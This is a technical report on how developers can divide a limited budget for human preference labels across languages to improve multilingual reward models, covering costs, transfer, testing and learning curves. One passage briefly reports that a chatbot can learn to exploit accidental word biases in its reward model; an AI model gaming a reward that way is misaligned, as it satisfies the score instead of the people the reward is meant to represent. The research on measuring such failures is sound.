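# Allocating limited preference-annotation budgets across many languages

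## Preference labels, reward models and the budget problem

Companies train chatbots in stages. A model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, then learns from examples of good answers, and in many cases then learns from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. People cannot judge every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would choose, and use its scores to train the chatbot. Most of the judgements behind today's reward models are in English, while the chatbots serve speakers of many other languages. A developer who wants to correct this can afford only a limited number of new judgements and must decide which languages to buy them in.

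### What an annotator records

The basic item is the preference comparison, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better answer. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe how Nvidia collects these labels. An annotator reads a conversation and two replies from different models. The annotator then picks one of six grades, from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or marks that neither reply is valid, and adds a justification of 10 to 50 English words. Annotators may search the web but may not use language models. Those working in languages other than English also rate a reply lower if it is in the wrong language.

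Three to five people grade each comparison independently. Wang and colleagues average the three closest grades, but discard the comparison if those three differ by more than two points. They also exclude ties, where the average rounds to zero, from training. Each usable label therefore requires at least three paid judgements, and part of the budget goes to comparisons that are never used for training.

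Other collections ask annotators for ratings. In *MENLO* (2025), by Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues at Meta, annotators in 47 language varieties grade each of two answers from 1 to 5, and the preference follows from the grades. Annotators for *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian collection, rate relevance and fluency and then choose a favourite. All of these formats reduce to a winner and a loser for each prompt, which is all the standard training method needs.

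### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a single number. Call this score *r(x, y)* for prompt *x* and answer *y*. The link between scores and choices comes from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that answer A beats answer B:

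$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the model until the choices people actually made become probable. With *y_w* for the chosen answer and *y_l* for the other, the loss on one comparison is the negative of the quantity that Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, maximise:

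$$L=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose a reward model gives two Swahili answers the scores 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model puts the chance that people choose the first answer at 69%. If they do, the loss is 0.37. If they choose the second, it is 1.17. The push on the score difference is proportional to the probability the model had assigned to the choice people did not make, 0.31 in one case and 0.69 in the other, so the surprising label pushes more than twice as hard. A label that the model already predicts with near certainty changes almost nothing, whatever it cost. (Wang and colleagues use a variant that also weights each comparison by the strength of the preference, so that "much better" counts for more than "slightly better".)

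The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding five points to every Ukrainian score therefore leaves the loss on Ukrainian comparisons unchanged. This limits what the usual test of a reward model can detect.

### Reward accuracy and the English gap

The usual test of a reward model is reward accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gets 50%. The English gap is reward accuracy in English minus reward accuracy in another language. It is meaningful only if the comparisons match across languages, because otherwise one language's test might contain harder prompts. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, built a matched test by machine-translating about 2,900 English comparisons into 23 languages. People then checked the translations, and the team dropped prompts with several errors or with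 concepts that don't carry over to other languages.

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran ArmoRM-8B, a 2024 reward model, on their own translated test. It scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish (10.3 points lower than English) and 69.6% in Chinese (20.8 points lower). Some of any such gap is due to the translation rather than the reward model, since Gureja and colleagues found that better translations raised the scores.

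Reward accuracy also does not capture the constant shift described above. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that was 93% accurate on safety comparisons in English and 87% accurate in Ukrainian. When they applied one cut-off score to both languages, as a content filter might, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. The shift is not this large in every reward model. *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) found average scores within about 0.9 points of each other across seven languages, compared with a spread of about 6 within each. However, those seven were all widely used European languages, and the highest scores in Zhou and colleagues' tests were for Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic. The shift is tolerable for a developer who only ranks answers to the same prompt, but not for one who relies on a cut-off. More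 comparisons within each language will not reliably remove it, because the training loss does not depend on it.

### Transfer, native labels and translated labels

A reward model trained on English comparisons usually does much better than chance in other languages. This is due to cross-lingual transfer, in which training data in one language improves performance in another. The effect can be large. The reward model in *CroCo*, which had preference training only in English, averaged 88.2% over 23 languages. Transfer depends on the underlying language model having already learned both languages. Low-resource languages, which have little text in the model's pretraining data, meet this condition least well.

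In-language data means training data in the language of the test, whatever its origin. The two main kinds are native labels and translated labels. A native label is a judgement by a fluent speaker who read the prompt and both answers in that language. A translated label is a comparison that software has translated from another language, with the original judgement kept. Hong and colleagues used software to translate 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, without asking speakers of those languages which answer was better.

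Translated labels cost little, but using them assumes that the better answer in English is also the better one in Korean. Wu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption for most content, but less safe where culture shapes the judgement. Translated labels also miss problems with wording, because an annotator who read only the English cannot have noticed that the Korean version sounds stilted. Labels from native speakers capture this even when the prompts began in English. For *MENLO*, the team wrote English templates, which native speakers translated and localised before others judged the answers.

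### What a native label costs

Annotators' wages depend partly on where they live, so wages alone do not make low-resource languages expensive. Outlier, Scale AI's annotation platform, hires worldwide and pays what is customary in the worker's country, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Outlier offers up to $30 an hour for Finnish (*Fluent in Finnish?*, an undated recruitment page), $11 for Malay (*Fluent in Malay?*) and $7.50 for Telugu (*Bring Your Voice to AI Training*). It says English speakers in the United States average $25. In 2023, Quartz found the task site Remotasks offering at most $4.51 an hour for Turkish and $15.50 for Catalan. A developer who recruits closer to home loses the lower rates. *CARE* (2025), a collection on cultural awareness, paid its Chinese, Arabic and Japanese annotators, most of them international students, $18 an hour.

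Much of the remaining cost is fixed for each language, regardless of how many labels the developer buys. Whitehouse and colleagues recruited speakers from the specific region of each variety, screened them with tests, and trained one or two experts per language to give feedback. In their first attempt at judging local tone, in five languages, ratings were within one point of each other only 75% of the time. After they rewrote the prompts and guidelines, the figure rose to 84%, although agreement in Italian fell. Somebody also has to verify that annotators are who they claim to be. AlgorithmWatch found a black market in annotator accounts. A worker in Nairobi told its reporters that he had been using an Italian one, so an account's registered country is poor evidence that its user reads the language.

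Disagreement between annotators also adds to the cost of reliable labels. Wu and colleagues cite agreement between pairs of human judges of 63% to 67% on summaries and chatbot answers. Suppose that each comparison has a right answer and that annotators err independently. Agreement of 65% then implies that a single annotator is right about 77% of the time and a majority of three about 87%, so tripling the cost of a label raises its accuracy by about ten percentage points. Real disagreement is partly a difference in taste, which more votes will not remove. Quality checks take a further share of the budget. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), which collects judgements about values rather than preference comparisons, assigns two native speakers to every item and a third to settle disputes. In each batch of 50 items, 10 have an answer that the organisers already expect, so a fifth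 of the work mainly tests the annotators.

In a made-up example, each label needs three judgements of ten minutes each, and 90% of comparisons survive filtering. At the top advertised wages, a usable label costs $16.67 in Finnish and $4.17 in Telugu, a fourfold difference. If recruitment, testing and guidelines add $5,000 per language, and the budget buys 500 labels in each, the costs rise to $26.67 and $14.17 per label, less than a twofold difference. At 100 labels per language, setup would make up most of the cost in both.

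### Why the simple rules go wrong

The developer has a fixed sum of money, a list of languages in which labels cost different amounts, a large stock of English comparisons, and a reward model that already works to some degree in every language on the list. A new label helps most in its own language and perhaps a little in others. The task is to find the allocation, meaning the number of labels to buy in each language, that makes the reward model most useful. The developer must also choose how to define "most useful", since the allocation with the best average over all users may bring no improvement in the worst-served language.

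Buying only English labels is the cheapest rule to administer, and strong transfer between languages partly justifies it. But English already has a very large number of labels, and ArmoRM-8B still showed the 20.8-point gap in Chinese after training on more than 550,000 examples. English comparisons also contain little about matters such as how to ask politely for a second helping at a family dinner in another country, the subject of one prompt in *MENLO*.

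*MENLO* has about the same number of comparisons in each language variety, about 137, or roughly 100 without the test set. An equal split is sensible for a test because it measures every variety about equally well. As a rule for buying training data, however, it gives Australian English as much as Nepali, although the existing English data should already serve Australians well. The rule is also ambiguous, because equal numbers of labels and equal sums of money are different allocations whenever label prices differ.

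Dividing the budget in proportion to each language's users gives very different shares depending on whose users one counts. The multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* follows the languages in ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023. Chinese makes up 30.2% of it and Polish 2.2%. *mR3* (2025) draws on 140,000 votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, where English accounts for 52%, Polish 10% and Chinese 5%. With English excluded, Polish would receive about 2% of the budget based on ShareGPT and 21% based on Chatbot Arena. Usage also reflects past quality. Wang and colleagues suspect that people sent ShareGPT's chatbot simpler requests in other languages because they had learned to expect less from it. A budget that follows usage can perpetuate poor quality by giving the fewest labels to the languages in which the model's performance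 has discouraged people from using it.

### Three separate decisions

Much of the discussion conflates three decisions: which languages to label, how many labels to buy in each, and how often each language appears in training. Each language chosen brings setup costs, so the first decision is expensive to revise. The number of labels determines how much new information the developer gets. The share of training examples drawn from a language is its mixing ratio, which the developer can change after all the labels are in without paying for more annotation.

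A developer might have 100,000 English comparisons and add 2,000 in Korean and 500 in Swahili. If each comparison is used once, Swahili makes up 0.5% of the training data. Repeating each Swahili comparison ten times raises that share to 4.7%, but there are still only 500 distinct Swahili judgements, and any mistakes in them are repeated too.

Experiments often settle only one of these decisions. Hong and colleagues compared reward models trained on 86,000 English comparisons with models trained on translations of the same comparisons. This isolates the effect of language at a fixed dataset size, but it doesn't show how much the first 1,000 native Korean labels would add to an existing English dataset. *Budget-Xfer* (2026) is closer to a budget experiment, but it tests finding names in text and classifying sentiment in African languages, and uses no preference data. Under a fixed budget, training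 on data from several source languages worked better than training on data from one, but how the budget was divided among several languages made little difference. Raising the budget for the name-finding task from 10,000 to 15,000 sentences made no real difference. These results may not hold for preference labels, because people disagree about them far more than about whether a word is a name.

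## How much of an English reward model carries over

Native labels are worth buying in a language only if the existing English reward model falls short there. A developer can check this by measuring the model's accuracy on comparisons in that language, or by using the model to improve a chatbot in that language and asking speakers whether the answers got better. The second check costs more but is closer to what the developer wants, and the two can give different results.

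### Improving a chatbot with another language's reward model

In the second check, Wu and colleagues trained a summarisation reward model in each of six languages (English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese) and used each one to improve summaries in all the others. They trained these models on human ratings of single summaries as good or bad. For open-ended dialogue, they used preference comparisons in English, Spanish and Russian.

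The study used the reward models in two ways. In best-of-n, the chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the chatbot until its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Judges compared the new output with the original chatbot's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. In the best cases, human judges preferred the new output more than 70% of the time. Translating the labels and training a new reward model in the target language did slightly worse than direct transfer, with average win rates of 57.5% and 58.8% when a language model was the judge.

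A reward model trained on another language sometimes beat one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that every reward model picks up accidental biases from its training data, such as giving higher scores to certain words. A chatbot writing in the same language can learn to exploit such a bias, while a chatbot writing in another language rarely produces those words. The paper's direct evidence for this is thin, because word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when a reward model scored text in its training language and 63% when it scored text in another.

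Reward accuracy predicted these gains poorly. In its own language, the Vietnamese reward model did about as well as always guessing the more common rating, yet it improved summaries in other languages. Wu and colleagues ranked the source languages by reward accuracy and by win rate, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.1, where 1 means identical rankings). This is partly because the labels were so subjective that accuracy was already near the rate at which people agree with each other. Mediocre reward accuracy is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a language needs labels.

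These models are now old, and all six languages have plenty of text online. In a more current test, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot write 64 answers to each prompt, scored them with their English-trained reward model, and trained the chatbot to favour the top answer over a clearly worse one. With the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM, a judge model preferred the trained version over the original in all seven main languages, with win rates of 53.8% to 58.4%. The method also helped in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. With a second judge model, the gains were smaller, and a smaller chatbot showed none in Danish or English. No human speakers took part, so the results for Maltese and Welsh depend on how well the judge models handle those languages.

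### English comparisons against their translations

Hong and colleagues trained some reward models on their 86,000 English comparisons and others on machine translations of the same comparisons. They started from two multilingual models with about three billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They tested the reward models on a translation of RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 English comparisons in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

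| Test language | Llama, trained on English | Llama, trained on test language | English gap of English-trained Llama | Qwen, trained on English | Qwen, trained on test language | English gap of English-trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 79.3% | 75.0% | 10.7 | 78.1% | 75.5% | 8.7 |
| Italian | 79.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 | 79.0% | 75.8% | 7.8 |
| Korean | 71.6% | 67.3% | 18.4 | 72.8% | 68.5% | 14.0 |
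| Chinese | 70.2% | 65.6% | 19.8 | 72.2% | 69.4% | 14.6 |

The English-trained model won every comparison, by 2.6 to 6.0 points, but was still far less accurate than it was in English. Results differed sharply by category. On Chinese chat, the English-trained Llama model scored 54.7%, barely better than guessing, while the Chinese-trained one scored 68.7%. On Chinese reasoning, the English-trained model led by 26.7 points. The four categories count equally in the average, so the reasoning result outweighs the chat result. Without reasoning, the Chinese-trained model leads by 2.8 points. Much of the reasoning category is mathematics and code, so a developer whose users mostly want conversation could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiment.

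A lack of Chinese comparisons in training does not explain the failure on chat, because Llama models trained only on the Spanish, Italian and Korean translations scored between 61% and 68% on Chinese chat. Those models were both trained and tested on machine-translated text, so familiarity with the style of translations may have helped them.

Hong and colleagues argue that English has an overall advantage because training on it disturbs the underlying model least. They fed each reward model the same passage in five languages, stacked the five internal representations into a matrix, and calculated how much of the matrix a single direction accounts for (the largest singular value divided by the sum of all five). A value near 1 means that the model represents the five languages almost identically. On this measure, English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original model, and Korean-trained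 ones moved furthest towards 1. This fits the accuracy results, but it is a correlation across a handful of models.

The advantage also shrank in a larger model. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on English was better by 0.9 points in Italian and 0.6 in Korean, and worse by 0.9 in Spanish. These differences are within the test's sampling error.

The Korean training set contained only the English judgements, in wording that translation may have damaged. It had no information about Korean preferences that the English set lacked, so these results do not measure the value of native labels. Many of the judgements also did not come from humans, since the reward model ArmoRM labelled 60,000 of the 108,000 comparisons from which Hong and colleagues drew their training set. The experiment is good evidence only against translating a large English dataset to train a small reward model.

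### Gaps across 23 languages

Four languages are too few to show where transfer fails. Gureja and colleagues tested more than 20 models from 2024 and earlier on *M-RewardBench*, their set of matched comparisons in 23 languages. Every model did worse outside English, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the kind of model. Conventional reward models, which output a score, lost more than 8 points on average, and the worst lost more than 13. General chatbots that read both answers and state which is better lost about 3 on average and 6 at worst. Conventional reward models seem to lose more of their base model's knowledge of other languages than chatbots that explain their choice.

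Averaged over all the models, reward accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, and languages with more available data generally did better. This six-point spread is small compared with the differences between models in a single language. In Hindi, a 13-billion-parameter reward model called Tülu 2.5 scored 56.3%, while a smaller one based on Llama 3.1 scored 72.9%. A developer with a weak result in Hindi should therefore try a different base model before paying for Hindi labels, since switching requires no annotation.

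The loss of accuracy also depended on the category. Among the ten best models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.2 points on chat and 2.3 on reasoning. One score-based model lost 20.8 points on chat. An arithmetic error is an error in any language, but judging a conversation depends more on how the answer reads.

Scores have risen a good deal since 2024, when the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5%. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured 90.8% for the chatbot Qwen3.6-35B-A3B acting as a judge, compared with the 88.2% already mentioned for their English-trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The reward model scored between 90.2% and 91.3% in German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies an average of about 87% in the remaining languages. Zhang and colleagues give no matching English score, so the current gap with English is unknown, but widely used languages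 have much less room for improvement than the 2024 figures suggest.

The benchmark can also detect less as a reward model's accuracy approaches that of the labels. Native speakers who checked a sample for Gureja and colleagues agreed with the final labels 94.2% of the time in Hindi, 95.3% in Indonesian and 98.0% in Spanish. When a reward model scores in the low nineties, its disagreements with the labels are almost as likely to come from errors in the labels as from errors in the model.

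### Where transfer fails

None of those 23 languages is truly low-resource. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two English-centred reward models on Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, four languages of eastern and north-eastern India. They machine-translated three English preference datasets and reviewed the translations by hand, with 700 test comparisons for each language in each dataset.

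On safety comparisons, the larger reward model scored 54.3% in Bodo and 43.8% in Santali. With 700 comparisons, guessing would score between about 46% and 54% in 95 of 100 tries, so the Bodo score is barely distinguishable from guessing and the Santali score is worse than guessing. In one example, where a user asks how to hotwire a car, the model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi but the unsafe answer higher in Bodo (−2.45 versus −3.64). The same model scored 85% on Hindi safety comparisons in tests by Zhou and colleagues, although those used different prompts.

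A score below 50% means that the model is reacting to something other than the quality of the answer, possibly surface features such as length, which can favour the right answer in one dataset and the wrong one in another. On a second dataset, the same model scored 61.0% in Santali. Disputed labels probably explain some of the low scores on that dataset and the third, since people often disagree about such comparisons even in English.

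Ghosal and colleagues addressed this without retraining the reward model. They used in-context learning, which places solved examples before the question. The examples come mostly from larger, related languages that the reward model handles better.

1. The developer collects 1,000 answers in the low-resource language and 5,000 in each of nine larger Indian languages, including Hindi and Bengali. Each answer needs only a mark of good or bad, which is cheaper than a preference comparison.
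2. A multilingual encoder turns the texts into lists of numbers, and the method keeps the larger languages whose average is closest to that of the target language.
3. A small search model, the retriever, learns which examples help. For each Bodo answer, it fetches 25 good and 25 bad answers in a related language and forms all 625 good-bad pairs. The reward model scores the Bodo answer with each pair in front of it. The retriever then learns to find the pair that moved the score furthest in the right direction, up for a good answer and down for a bad one.
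4. When a new Bodo answer arrives, the retriever picks examples for it and the reward model scores the answer with those examples in view.

On the safety comparisons, this raised accuracy from 54.3% to 64.3% in Bodo, from 43.8% to 67.9% in Santali, from 47.9% to 62.8% in Manipuri and from 62.5% to 77.7% in Odia. The related languages account for only part of the gain. With target-language examples alone, a retriever trained only to find relevant examples averaged 57.8% across the four languages. Training it on good-bad pairs raised the average to 64.3%, and adding the related languages raised it to 68.1%.

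So the method makes a small set of purchased annotations more useful but still requires them, and a reward model that ranks two thirds of Santali comparisons correctly is still weak. Both reward models also date from 2024. A newer base model may handle Bodo better, and a developer would have to test that before assuming that either the failure or the fix still applies.

### Ranking answers and comparing scores

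Reward accuracy does not reflect the constant score shifts between languages described earlier. Zhou and colleagues measured these shifts by giving four reward models the same content in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher for languages with less web text (rank correlation −0.81). Greek had the highest average score and English the lowest.

One of their prompts asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The worse of two answers, which accepts the premise, scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. The reward model preferred the better answer in both languages, so reward accuracy counts both cases as correct. A filter with one cut-off for all languages would block the bad answer in English and let it through in Ukrainian. With the cut-off at the median score, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 points between languages. Even among languages with reward accuracy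 above 95%, the share differed by up to 34 points.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that reward models give higher scores when they are uncertain. They measured how surprising each answer was to the underlying language model, and languages with more surprising text got higher scores. But a language's identity still predicted its scores after they accounted for surprise, and within a single language the more surprising chat answers tended to score lower, so uncertainty is at best part of the cause. Translation could be another part. Zhou and colleagues describe *M-RewardBench* as professionally translated by humans, but the team that built it used Google Translate.

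The nearly equal averages that Zhang and colleagues found across seven European languages are consistent with this. The researchers scored answers that a chatbot had written separately in each language, so the content was not matched. If the chatbot wrote slightly worse Danish and the reward model gave Danish answers slightly higher scores for the same quality, the two effects would cancel out. Zhang and colleagues' method also needed only correct rankings within each language, because it compares answers to the same prompt.

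A constant shift in scores between languages is cheap to correct because it needs no preference labels. The developer can translate a few hundred answers, score them in every language and subtract the average difference. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a correction like this cut the differences in pass rates by 60.9% on average. The rest remained because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and because some individual answers gain or lose more from translation than the average does. The correction also relies on software to identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, a common tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%. A developer who sees uneven pass rates should try the correction first and use preference labels to fix wrong rankings.

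### What translated test sets miss

Almost all the accuracy figures above come from translated tests. These tests are cheap to produce and matched across languages, so they are good for finding large failures such as the one in Santali, but they miss problems in the areas where native labels should help most.

The prompts come from English speakers. Gureja and colleagues removed some of them, including requests for words that rhyme with "moon" and for corrections to English grammar. That was sensible for a matched test, but they did not add equivalent requests from Hindi or Korean speakers. A reward model could therefore be very bad at judging Korean verse or levels of politeness without getting a lower score.

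The answers are also translated, from fluent English, so they contain the translator's mistakes rather than those a chatbot makes when writing in a low-resource language, such as drifting into English, inventing words or using a tone that no native speaker would. Translation mistakes can make a reward model look worse than it is. Using Google Translate instead of an older open system raised scores by 1 to 3 points. A two-point gap may therefore be due more to the translation than to the reward model.

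Finally, the translated test's labels carry over English judgements. Gureja and colleagues had Indonesian and Spanish speakers on their own team judge 50 random comparisons, and in some cases the speaker did not prefer the answer that was better in English. In one example, a question about herbal remedies for anxiety, one answer gave general guidance and the other declined to help. They state that the benchmark does not test cultural preferences of this kind. If speakers of a language systematically prefer something different, a reward model that learns their preference will lose accuracy on a translated test. A developer who measures progress only with such a test could conclude that good native labels were a waste of money.

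### How many test labels to buy

Some of the native labels must therefore go into a test set, and the number depends on how small a difference the developer needs to see. If a reward model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent comparisons, the measured accuracy will fall within this distance of the true value 95% of the time:

$$\text{margin}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 75% accuracy with 500 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1875/500), or 3.8 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. The table applies this to a made-up budget of 20,000 labels for ten languages.

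| Test comparisons per language | Margin at 75% accuracy | Total for ten languages | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.5 points | 1,000 | 5% |
| 250 | ±5.4 points | 2,500 | 12.5% |
| 500 | ±3.8 points | 5,000 | 25% |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 points | 10,000 | 50% |

Existing datasets are often too small for this purpose. *MENLO* sets aside about 37 test comparisons per language variety, which gives a margin of error of 14 points. *M-RewardBench* has about 2,900 comparisons per language, but only 296 are in its chat category, which gives a margin of about 5 points.

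An English gap is the difference between two measured accuracies, so it is less certain than either. Suppose the reward model scores 90% in English and 75% in Korean on 500 comparisons each. If the two tests are unrelated, the margin on the 15-point gap is 4.6 points. Matched comparisons do better, because a confusing prompt tends to be confusing in both languages. Let *b* be the share of comparisons that the model gets right only in English, and *c* the share that it gets right only in Korean. The gap is *b* − *c*, and its margin is:

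$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With *b* at 18% and *c* at 3%, the margin falls to 3.8 points. The same formula applies when comparing a reward model before and after it trains on new labels. Suppose the new labels correct the model's errors on 8% of the test comparisons and introduce errors on 6%, for a gain of two points. The developer needs about 1,340 test comparisons to reduce the margin to the size of that gain. With 500 per language, a two-point improvement in one language can't be reliably distinguished from sampling error.

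More comparisons do not help if label quality differs between languages. By the earlier estimate, a single annotator picks the right answer about 77% of the time and a majority of three about 87%. A reward model that is right 85% of the time in both English and Swahili would therefore appear to score 76% against English labels from three annotators and 69% against Swahili labels from one. The developer would see a seven-point English advantage that does not exist, and might spend the training budget on closing it. Test labels should have the same number of votes in every language.

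The number of comparisons needed for testing does not depend on the size of the budget, so reserving a fixed percentage is a poor rule. At 500 per language, testing ten languages would take 5% of a budget of 100,000 labels and all of a budget of 5,000. The developer can start with about 100 native comparisons in each language, which is enough to tell a reward model near chance from one at 75%. Together, the ten sets measure average accuracy to within about 2.7 points. The developer can then expand the test to 500 only in languages where a more precise estimate would change which labels to buy. If four of the ten languages need this, the tests take 2,600 labels, or 13% of the 20,000. With only a few hundred labels per language, the developer should give up on measuring small gains in each language and judge the purchase by the average across them. A test set can be reused for every later version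 of the reward model, provided that nobody trains on it.

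## How much in-language data closes the gap

Once a test shows that a reward model isn't accurate enough in some language, the developer needs to know how many labels would fix it. They can read this from a learning curve, which plots performance against the number of labelled examples. Hardly anyone has measured these curves for reward accuracy in individual languages, so most of the evidence comes from training chatbots.

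### Reading a learning curve

Suppose that a reward model scores 90% in English and 75% in Korean before it trains on any Korean comparisons. A developer buys Korean labels in stages and retrains the model after each purchase, with these made-up results:

| Korean comparisons | Reward accuracy in Korean | Share of the English gap closed | Share closed per thousand labels since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
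| 0 | 75% | 0% | – |
| 1,000 | 81% | 40% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 83% | 53% | 13% |
| 4,000 | 84% | 60% | 3% |
| 8,000 | 84% | 60% | 0% |

The curve starts at 75%, the level cross-lingual transfer reaches without any Korean labels. The gain from each further label is large at first but falls quickly, and the curve plateaus at 84%. More labels of the same kind will not close the remaining six-point gap.

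Let *A(n)* be the accuracy in a language after training on *n* in-language comparisons, and *E* the English accuracy before the purchase. The share of the English gap closed is:

$$S(n)=\frac{A(n)-A(0)}{E-A(0)}$$

Between two points on the curve, the share closed per thousand labels is:

$$1000\times\frac{S(n_2)-S(n_1)}{n_2-n_1}$$

A developer deciding whether to buy more labels should use the rate at which the most recent ones closed the gap. The first 4,000 Korean labels closed an average of 15% of the gap per thousand, but the last 2,000 of them closed only about 3% per thousand.

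The share of the gap closed can mislead when the gap was small to begin with. A one-point gain closes half of a two-point gap but only a twentieth of a twenty-point gap, so it helps to report the gain in points as well. The formula holds the English score fixed because the gap can also shrink when training on other languages makes the model worse in English.

### Few curves exist for reward accuracy

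*Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a curve of this kind. The team trained a Chinese reward model on 37,618 comparisons labelled by people and 332,370 labelled by GPT-4o, and found that accuracy rose with the number of Chinese comparisons. The finished model scored 85.7% on prompts from public Chinese datasets and 83.2% on instructions from real users, while the best existing reward models scored about 75% on both. Chinese labels may not explain the whole difference, because the models differ in other ways too. The team also collected its human training labels and its test labels by the same procedure, which favours its own model.

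Whitehouse and colleagues trained language models to grade pairs of answers, using native labels for about 95 comparisons in each of 47 language varieties. They measured accuracy only before and after training, not at intermediate amounts of data. Accuracy at predicting a win, a loss or a tie rose from 57.1% to 60.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 56.3% to 62.6% for the larger Llama 4 Scout. Dividing Llama's gain by 95 labels gives 67 points per thousand labels, but that rate cannot continue for long, and the calculation ignores any help from the other 46 varieties. Dividing the gain by all 4,443 training comparisons gives 1.4 points per thousand. The value of a language's own labels probably lies somewhere between these two figures, but the experiment does not show where.

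The training method also mattered. Training Qwen on the same comparisons to output grades without reasoning first lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points. Training on only the English comparisons left the model worse than it was without training, although that set was much smaller.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) examines how much prior training on other languages helps in a new one. Ordinary training adjusts a model's settings to work well in the training languages, while meta-learning adjusts them so that a little training in a new language gives good results. In each round, the method takes a training step on a batch from one language, measures the loss on a fresh batch in that language, and adjusts the settings from before the step to reduce that loss.

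Given 100 comparisons each in Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian, reward models with this head start were more accurate than those without it. Lin and colleagues plotted accuracy against training steps, so their curves do not show the effect of adding more comparisons.

They did vary the number of comparisons when training chatbots with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss as a reward model, but replaces the score with how much more likely the chatbot has become to write the answer. The table shows how often the trained chatbot beat the original, averaged over French, Catalan and Romanian, for BLOOM, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2022.

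| Earlier preference training | 100 comparisons | 8,000 comparisons | 40,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 61.2% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on four related languages | 56.7% | 61.3% | 71.5% |
| Meta-learning on four related languages | 59.5% | 65.5% | 69.0% |

Without meta-learning, the win rate rose by about 1 point per thousand comparisons up to 8,000 and by 0.18 points per thousand after that. With meta-learning, 100 comparisons did almost as well as 8,000 without it. Comparisons a developer already has in related languages can therefore replace a large part of the first batch it would otherwise buy in a new language, at least for a weak model.

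The win rates come from a judge that Lin and colleagues trained on the same dataset, so they measure agreement with that dataset's labels. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) describes those labels as ChatGPT's rankings of answers translated back into English, so they are not native.

In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025), the gains level off sooner. The first 1,000 prompts per language raised a chatbot's win rate by 7.72 points, and the next 4,000 raised it by only 1.24, or 0.31 points per thousand. The labels came from a model trained on English preferences, so the gains may have leveled off because the chatbot had already learned most of what it could from those preferences.

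### Preference training in one, five and 23 languages

Adding comparisons in new languages usually increases both the number of languages and the amount of data. Dang and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot that covers 23 languages, on four datasets. Three had about 50,000 comparisons each, the first in one language, the second in five and the third in all 23. The fourth had 10,000 comparisons in each of the 23 languages.

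The researchers trained the chatbot on each dataset in two ways, with DPO and with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained version's responses with the original chatbot's on 200 prompts per language. Because ties were allowed, the table gives the win rate minus the loss rate, in percentage points. The figures for the other 22 languages are calculated from the published averages.

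| Training data | Comparisons per language | DPO, English | DPO, other 22 languages | RLOO, English | RLOO, other 22 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 18.5 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Five languages | 10,000 | 22.0 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 18.3 |
| 23 languages, same total | about 2,200 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, larger total | 10,000 | 26.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

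The DPO results show a benefit from in-language data. Training on five languages produced a score of 3.8 on the 18 languages with no data of their own. Spreading the same total number of comparisons across 23 languages produced a score of 10.0 on the 22 languages other than English. About 2,200 comparisons per language therefore added roughly six points.

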